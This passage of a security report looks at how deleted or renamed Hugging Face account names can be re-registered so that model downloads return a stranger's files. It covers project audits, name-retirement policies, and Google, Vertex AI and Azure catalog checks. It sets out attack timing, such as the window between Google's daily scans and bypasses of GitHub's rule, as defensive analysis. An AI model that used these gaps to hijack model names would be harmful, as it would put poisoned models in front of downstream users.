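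Checking signatures is less developed. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that operators still had to set up the check themselves for models that a service downloads at startup. Red Hat distributes a tool that checks models already on disk, but operators have to mark the deployments it should cover. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used platform for running models, which was still under review. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a release of the OpenSSF format's Python software, is labeled an alpha, meaning an early version.

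Hugging Face also lets authors sign their commits. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found signed commits in fewer than 2% of the hub's models. That share may have risen since, but signing can do little for models whose authors left without signing anything. An organization that keeps a private copy of such a model can sign the copy with its own key, so it can at least detect later changes.

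### Auditing one project

An audit can find orphaned names before a stranger registers them. Suppose the university decides to audit its monitoring station.

The auditor first lists every model identifier in the project. Bandit finds unpinned loading calls in Python code. The auditor also needs to search the text of the whole project for names that appear elsewhere, such as in settings files.

The station's cache provides a second list of models. Hugging Face's *Cache-system reference* describes a function, `scan_cache_dir`, that reports each cached model and the commit hashes of its stored versions. This can reveal models that aren't named in the code, such as an adapter's base model.

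Some of these names may no longer be needed. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found that developers sometimes add a model only to test another one. If nobody uses the test any more, deleting the name is the easiest fix.

The auditor then requests each remaining identifier from the hub and looks up its author's page. The program that makes the requests must not follow redirects automatically, or a model that has moved will look as if it is still at its old address. The results might look like this:

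| Identifier in the project | Hub's reply | Author's page | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `TarnAudio/birdcall` | 307, to `CorvidWorks/birdcall` | Missing | Change to the new name at once and pin it |
| `MarshBio/frogcall` | 404 | Missing | Switch to another model, or make a private copy from the cache |
| `HeronLab/denoise` | 404 | Exists | Ask HeronLab whether the model is private or deleted |
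| `OrioleSound/segment` | 307, to `OrioleLabs/segment` | Exists | Change to the new name and pin it |
| `WrenLab/owl-adapter` | Model found | Exists | Pin it and check the base model in its settings file |

The first two are the most urgent because their authors' accounts are gone. Legit Security recommends replacing every redirected name with the name it redirects to, which removes the dependence on the old account.

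To pin `CorvidWorks/birdcall`, the auditor should start with the commit hash in the station's cache. The transfer should have kept the model's history, so that commit should also exist at the new address. The university already knows this version works, but the latest one might behave differently.

The owl adapter needs more work because its settings file still refers to `TarnAudio/birdcall`. The university can't edit WrenLab's repository, but it can make a private copy of the adapter and correct the name there. It should also tell WrenLab, since other people who use the adapter have the same problem.

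### Auditing after a takeover

If a stranger had registered TarnAudio the week before, the same audit would have found nothing wrong with `TarnAudio/birdcall`, because the redirect would be gone and the author page would exist. These checks show whether the name has an owner today, but not whether the owner has changed.

To find a takeover, the auditor needs an earlier record to compare with. Three kinds are useful:

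- **Commit hashes.** If a commit in the station's cache no longer exists in the repository on the hub, somebody may have replaced the repository.
- **Redirects.** If last year's audit found that `TarnAudio/birdcall` redirected to CorvidWorks and it now leads to a model of its own, somebody has published a new repository at the old address.
- **Creation dates.** If the hub gives a creation date later than the station's first download, the repository can't be the one the station originally used.

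Comparing commit hashes alone could miss a replacement repository if a stranger has uploaded the original history to it, because the old commit would be there. The creation date should still reveal the replacement. According to Hugging Face's API documentation, the hub began storing creation dates in March 2022 and gives no earlier date for any model. Comparing creation dates still works for older models, since a replacement made in 2025 would have a much later date.

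None of these signs proves an attack, since the original owner may have replaced the repository. The auditor should stop the program from loading new versions, keep the cache as evidence and contact the original author through a channel other than the hub.

A container that starts with an empty disk has no old cache to examine, so the university should save the audit results with the project's code. The record for each model should include the identifier, commit hash, creation date, any redirect and, if the model is signed, the signer's identity. The university should repeat the audit regularly, because an author can delete an account the day after an audit. Unpinned models need the most frequent checks, since a stranger could take over a name and deliver new files between audits.

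## How hubs and cloud catalogs can close the gap

An audit protects one project and has to be repeated. Nobody is likely to audit an abandoned demo or a notebook that a teacher posted two years ago. Hugging Face and the cloud providers control which files a model name returns, so they can protect the people who run those too.

### Retiring freed names

When a hub retires a name, nobody can register it again. Requests for a deleted model keep failing, and requests for a moved model keep reaching its new address. This protects every catalog and notebook that fetches models from the hub, and users don't have to change anything. But retiring a name doesn't restore a deleted model, and it doesn't help if a stranger has already registered the name. It also wouldn't stop an attacker from using a hyphen to take over a Space's web address, because that attacker registers an account name that nobody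 has used before.

A hub could retire every freed name, only the popular ones, or only those that somebody asks it to block.

Blocking a name on request takes the least work but protects the fewest people, because somebody has to notice that the name is at risk and write to the hub. The former owner is best placed to do that, but has just left and may not know who still uses the models. Hugging Face blocked `sberbank-ai` on request, after Legit Security had registered it.

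GitHub retires popular names under a published rule. It announced the rule in 2018 for repositories with at least 100 clones (full copies) in a week, according to *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2026), a study of how iOS apps get their software libraries. GitHub now retires a public repository's old name when its owner renames the account, if any of these is true:

- The repository had more than 100 clones in the week before the rename.
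- It had more than 100 uses of GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, in that week.
- It contains an automation step listed on GitHub Marketplace.

One week of clones is a reasonable measure for code that automated builds clone many times a day. It works less well for models, because a machine with a cached copy rarely downloads the model again. Suppose 3,000 monitoring stations use `TarnAudio/birdcall`, and each downloads it only when somebody replaces the disk, about once every two years. Together they would average about 29 downloads a week, well below GitHub's threshold. If the stations run only during the spring migration and TarnAudio deletes its account in December, the count for the week before deletion could be zero.

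A hub could also detect many of the cached copies by counting the short requests that the library sends to check for a new version. But a station that is switched off for the winter doesn't send these requests either.

GitHub uses a different measure for container images. It retires the old name of a public image with more than 5,000 downloads, and its page gives no time limit for that count, so an image still qualifies when its users have been inactive for months. A hub that used total downloads for models would retire some names that nobody needs any more, but that would do little harm.

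Either measure can miss a model that has moved. GitHub's rule covers repositories that are in the account when the owner renames it. TarnAudio transferred `birdcall` to CorvidWorks before deleting its account, so a rule that covered only the remaining repositories would retire nothing. To catch this case, the hub would have to count requests still being redirected from the old address.

GitHub has had trouble enforcing its rule, which retires the combination of owner and repository name. A stranger can register the old owner name but can't create the old repository under it, so GitHub has to block every operation that could produce the retired combination. Checkmarx's *Persistent Threat* describes a flaw in the timing of two such operations, creating a repository and renaming an account, that could have let an attacker get around the block. GitHub fixed it. According to Computer Weekly, it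 was the fourth bypass researchers had found, and three of them dated from 2022. Blocking the whole owner name would be simpler to enforce, since the stranger would have no account in which to create the repository.

Even so, retiring combinations would probably suit Hugging Face well, even without a popularity threshold. At 50 characters each, all 3.3 million public model identifiers now on the hub would take up only about 160 megabytes. The company could retire every identifier whose owner leaves and still let someone else register the account name. A new owner of the TarnAudio name could then use any model name except `birdcall`. They could still exploit the old model's reputation by publishing a `birdcall-v2`, but they would have to persuade people to choose it, because no existing program would request it.

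### Why some names should return

Retiring every account name would be safer still, but people want those names. Gu and colleagues found that 4,329 of the 8,462 organizations with Spaces on Hugging Face (51%) had the same name as an organization on GitHub. Some of these matches are probably coincidences, but many organizations seem to prefer one name everywhere. If the hub retired every account name, anyone who registered an organization's name before it joined and then deleted the account would block that name for good. A troublemaker could do this to hundreds of companies on purpose.

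Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used version of Linux, was one such latecomer. In *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF*, Kastner (2025) asked other members in May whether the project controlled the existing `debian` organization on Hugging Face. The hub lets people join an organization automatically if their email address is at its domain. Kastner couldn't join `debian` that way and concluded that it had no link to debian.org. He contacted Hugging Face and set up a temporary organization called `DebianOrg` while the company dealt with the claim. He later reported that Hugging Face had transferred the name and that another user with a debian.org address had joined automatically.

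The `debian` case shows that Hugging Face can move a name to a claimant by hand, although somebody already held that name and it had not been freed for reuse. The company could do the same with retired names, so that a rightful owner who arrived late could still get a "permanently" retired name.

Hugging Face doesn't offer this as a general service. In the undated forum thread *Claiming inactive username*, a user asked about a name whose holder had no models or datasets and seemed long inactive. The reply was that the company had no policy on inactive usernames, and neither removed inactive accounts nor transferred their names. This is good for security, because an author who stops logging in keeps the namespace and the models stay where they are. But it also meant that the user couldn't have a name with no models attached. Yet if an owner has deleted an account and Hugging Face hasn't blocked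 the name, a stranger can register it, even though thousands of programs might still use it.

Handling claims takes staff time, and an employee who believed a false claim would give an attacker the name the hub was trying to protect. Retiring model identifiers separately would make such mistakes less serious, because an impostor who persuaded staff to release `TarnAudio` still couldn't publish `TarnAudio/birdcall`.

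### Google's daily scan

A cloud provider can refuse to deploy a model from Hugging Face, even though it can't control who registers names there. According to Unit 42, Google introduced a daily scan for missing authors after the 2025 demonstrations, and the scan blocks deployment of their models by marking them "verification unsuccessful".

This stops an attacker from using names that were orphaned long ago, provided nobody has registered them yet. It doesn't reliably stop a quick attacker. Suppose the scan runs at 02:00 and checks only whether the author's account exists:

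| Time | Event | What a new deployment loads |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 02:00 | The scan finds the TarnAudio account | TarnAudio's model |
| Monday, 10:00 | TarnAudio deletes its account and models | Nothing, because the download fails |
| Monday, 11:00 | A stranger registers TarnAudio and publishes `birdcall` | The stranger's model |
| Tuesday, 02:00 | The scan finds a TarnAudio account | The stranger's model |

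The model never gets the warning mark, because an account called TarnAudio existed at both scans. The stranger had 16 hours to register the name in this example and would have had almost 24 if TarnAudio had left just after a scan. That is plenty of time for a program that checks the authors of all the models in the catalog every few minutes. (The attack still fails if Hugging Face has blocked the name.)

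A slower attacker might succeed too. If nobody registers TarnAudio on Monday, Tuesday's scan marks the model and customers can't deploy it. If a stranger then registers the name on Thursday, and each day's scan overrides the last, Friday's scan will find an account and could make the model deployable again. Unit 42 doesn't say whether the mark stays until a person has reviewed the model. Keeping it until then would take Google very little work and would stop the slower attack.

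Running the scan every hour would shorten the gap but wouldn't help once a stranger has taken the name. The scan checks only that an account exists, not that it is the same account as before. To check that, Google would have to keep a record of each model and compare it with the hub's current data. The record could include the repository's creation date and the commit hash that Google tested, as in an audit after a takeover.

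Google could also make the comparison at each deployment, which would close the gap between scans. The endpoint would have to download the exact version that Google just checked. If it requested the latest version by name instead, the stranger could still change the files between the check and the download.

Google has published little about these checks. The Google Cloud page about Hugging Face models lists only one daily check, a malware scan, and doesn't mention changes of owner or commit hashes. Unit 42's account is the only source on the scan for missing authors, so Google may compare more than Unit 42 describes.

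### What a catalog could store

A catalog entry that contains only a name will point to any new owner of that name. The provider can fix this by storing more than the name in the entry.

When a provider tests a model, it can store the commit hash of the version it tested and make every endpoint request that version. This pins the model once for all the provider's customers and takes 40 characters of storage per model. However, somebody has to test each new version before customers can use it, and deployments still fail if the author deletes the model.

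A provider that stores its own copy of the tested files can keep deploying the model after its author has left the hub. Storing files costs more than storing hashes. If models averaged 5 gigabytes, a catalog of 10,000 would need 50 terabytes in every region that served them all. The provider also needs the right to distribute each model, and has to watch for models that authors withdraw because of a serious fault.

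The copy must not update itself by name, because if someone else has taken over the name, it will download their files, as an unpinned remote repository in Artifactory would.

If a hub gives each account a number that it never reuses, a cloud catalog can store the model owner's number and refuse updates if the repository's owner later has a different one. Unlike a stored hash, this lets the original author publish corrections without a new review each time.

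PyPI, the main public site for Python packages, already does something similar for projects that publish releases directly from automated jobs on GitHub. PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* explains that the site checks the ID number GitHub assigns to the repository's owner, to guard against someone re-registering a deleted account's name. A stranger who did this would have a different number, and PyPI would reject the release.

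An account number doesn't help if an attacker breaks into the original account, because the number stays the same. A legitimate transfer does change it, so when `birdcall` moved to CorvidWorks, someone at the provider would have had to confirm the new owner. A provider could store both the number and the hash, and use the number to decide which new versions to test.

### What Vertex AI and Azure use now

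Google and Microsoft both now offer stored copies of some models. Neither company's public documentation describes a check on the owner's account number. The routes that customers can use differ in where the files come from:

| Route | Source of the files at deployment | What the customer can specify |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex AI, caching off | Hugging Face | The model's name |
| Vertex AI, caching on | Google's copy | The model's name |
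| Azure's older registry | Hugging Face, at least for some models | The name and a catalog version number |
| Foundry Managed Compute | Microsoft's copy | The name and the version of Microsoft's copy |

**Vertex AI.** According to Google Cloud, customers who use the Python library choose a model by its ID. Google Cloud's reference page lists the model settings for a deployment request. They include an access token, a display name and an option to use a cached version instead of downloading the files from Hugging Face, but not a commit hash or anything that identifies the owner. Google could still pin a version internally, but customers can't request one through these settings.

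The page recommends the cached version for customers whose networks have limited internet access. Neither the page nor Salva's announcement of cached copies specifies which commit the cache holds or when Google refreshes it. The cache would protect customers well if Google keeps the version it tested, but if Google refreshes it by name, customers might get a stranger's files faster than before.

An entry from Azure's older registry helps explain the Azure takeover. A user posted the entry, version 12 of `openai-gpt`, in the forum thread *How to download models from HuggingFace through Azure Machine Learning Registry*, last active in June 2024. The entry stores the model's hub name as an endpoint setting, but its storage path is empty, so the user got an error when trying to download the model through Azure's own tool. It also shows no commit hash, so the "12" apparently numbered the catalog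 entry and not the files.

That entry is more than two years old, and Microsoft may have changed the format since. But Azure was still downloading at least some models at deployment in January 2026. *Unlocking Hugging Face Gated Models in Microsoft Foundry* (2026), by a Microsoft employee posting as vaidyas, explains that a model with restricted access downloads to the customer's endpoint once Hugging Face has checked the customer's access token. (Microsoft Foundry is the new name of Azure AI Foundry.)

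An endpoint can download a stranger's files from Hugging Face before the model starts. Customers could easily miss this because Microsoft also says its AI platforms run entirely on its own servers, with "no runtime connections to the model providers". That statement is about data privacy, and it may well be true that a running model sends nothing back to its author.

Microsoft's newer service, Foundry Managed Compute, is the clearest example of a catalog that keeps its own copies. Customers request a numbered version from Microsoft's registry. If a stranger later registered the author's name, that stored version would not change.

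Microsoft's *Deploy open-source models with managed compute (Preview)* says that customers have to register for the service and advises against using it in production. The service covers only a selection of models, and Hugging Face still documents the separate route through Azure Machine Learning endpoints.

New versions could also bring the problem back. Customers can set a deployment to update automatically to each new default version Microsoft publishes. If Microsoft made that version from a repository that had a new owner, those customers would get the new owner's files. Hugging Face describes the checks a model goes through before Microsoft publishes it, and none of them covers a change of owner. The comparison with the model card wouldn't reveal a takeover, because the new owner writes the card and uploads the weights.

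Microsoft selects mostly popular, recent models, so it is less likely to fetch one from an abandoned account. It could rule out the remaining cases by recording the owner's account number at the first download and checking that it hasn't changed before downloading each new version.
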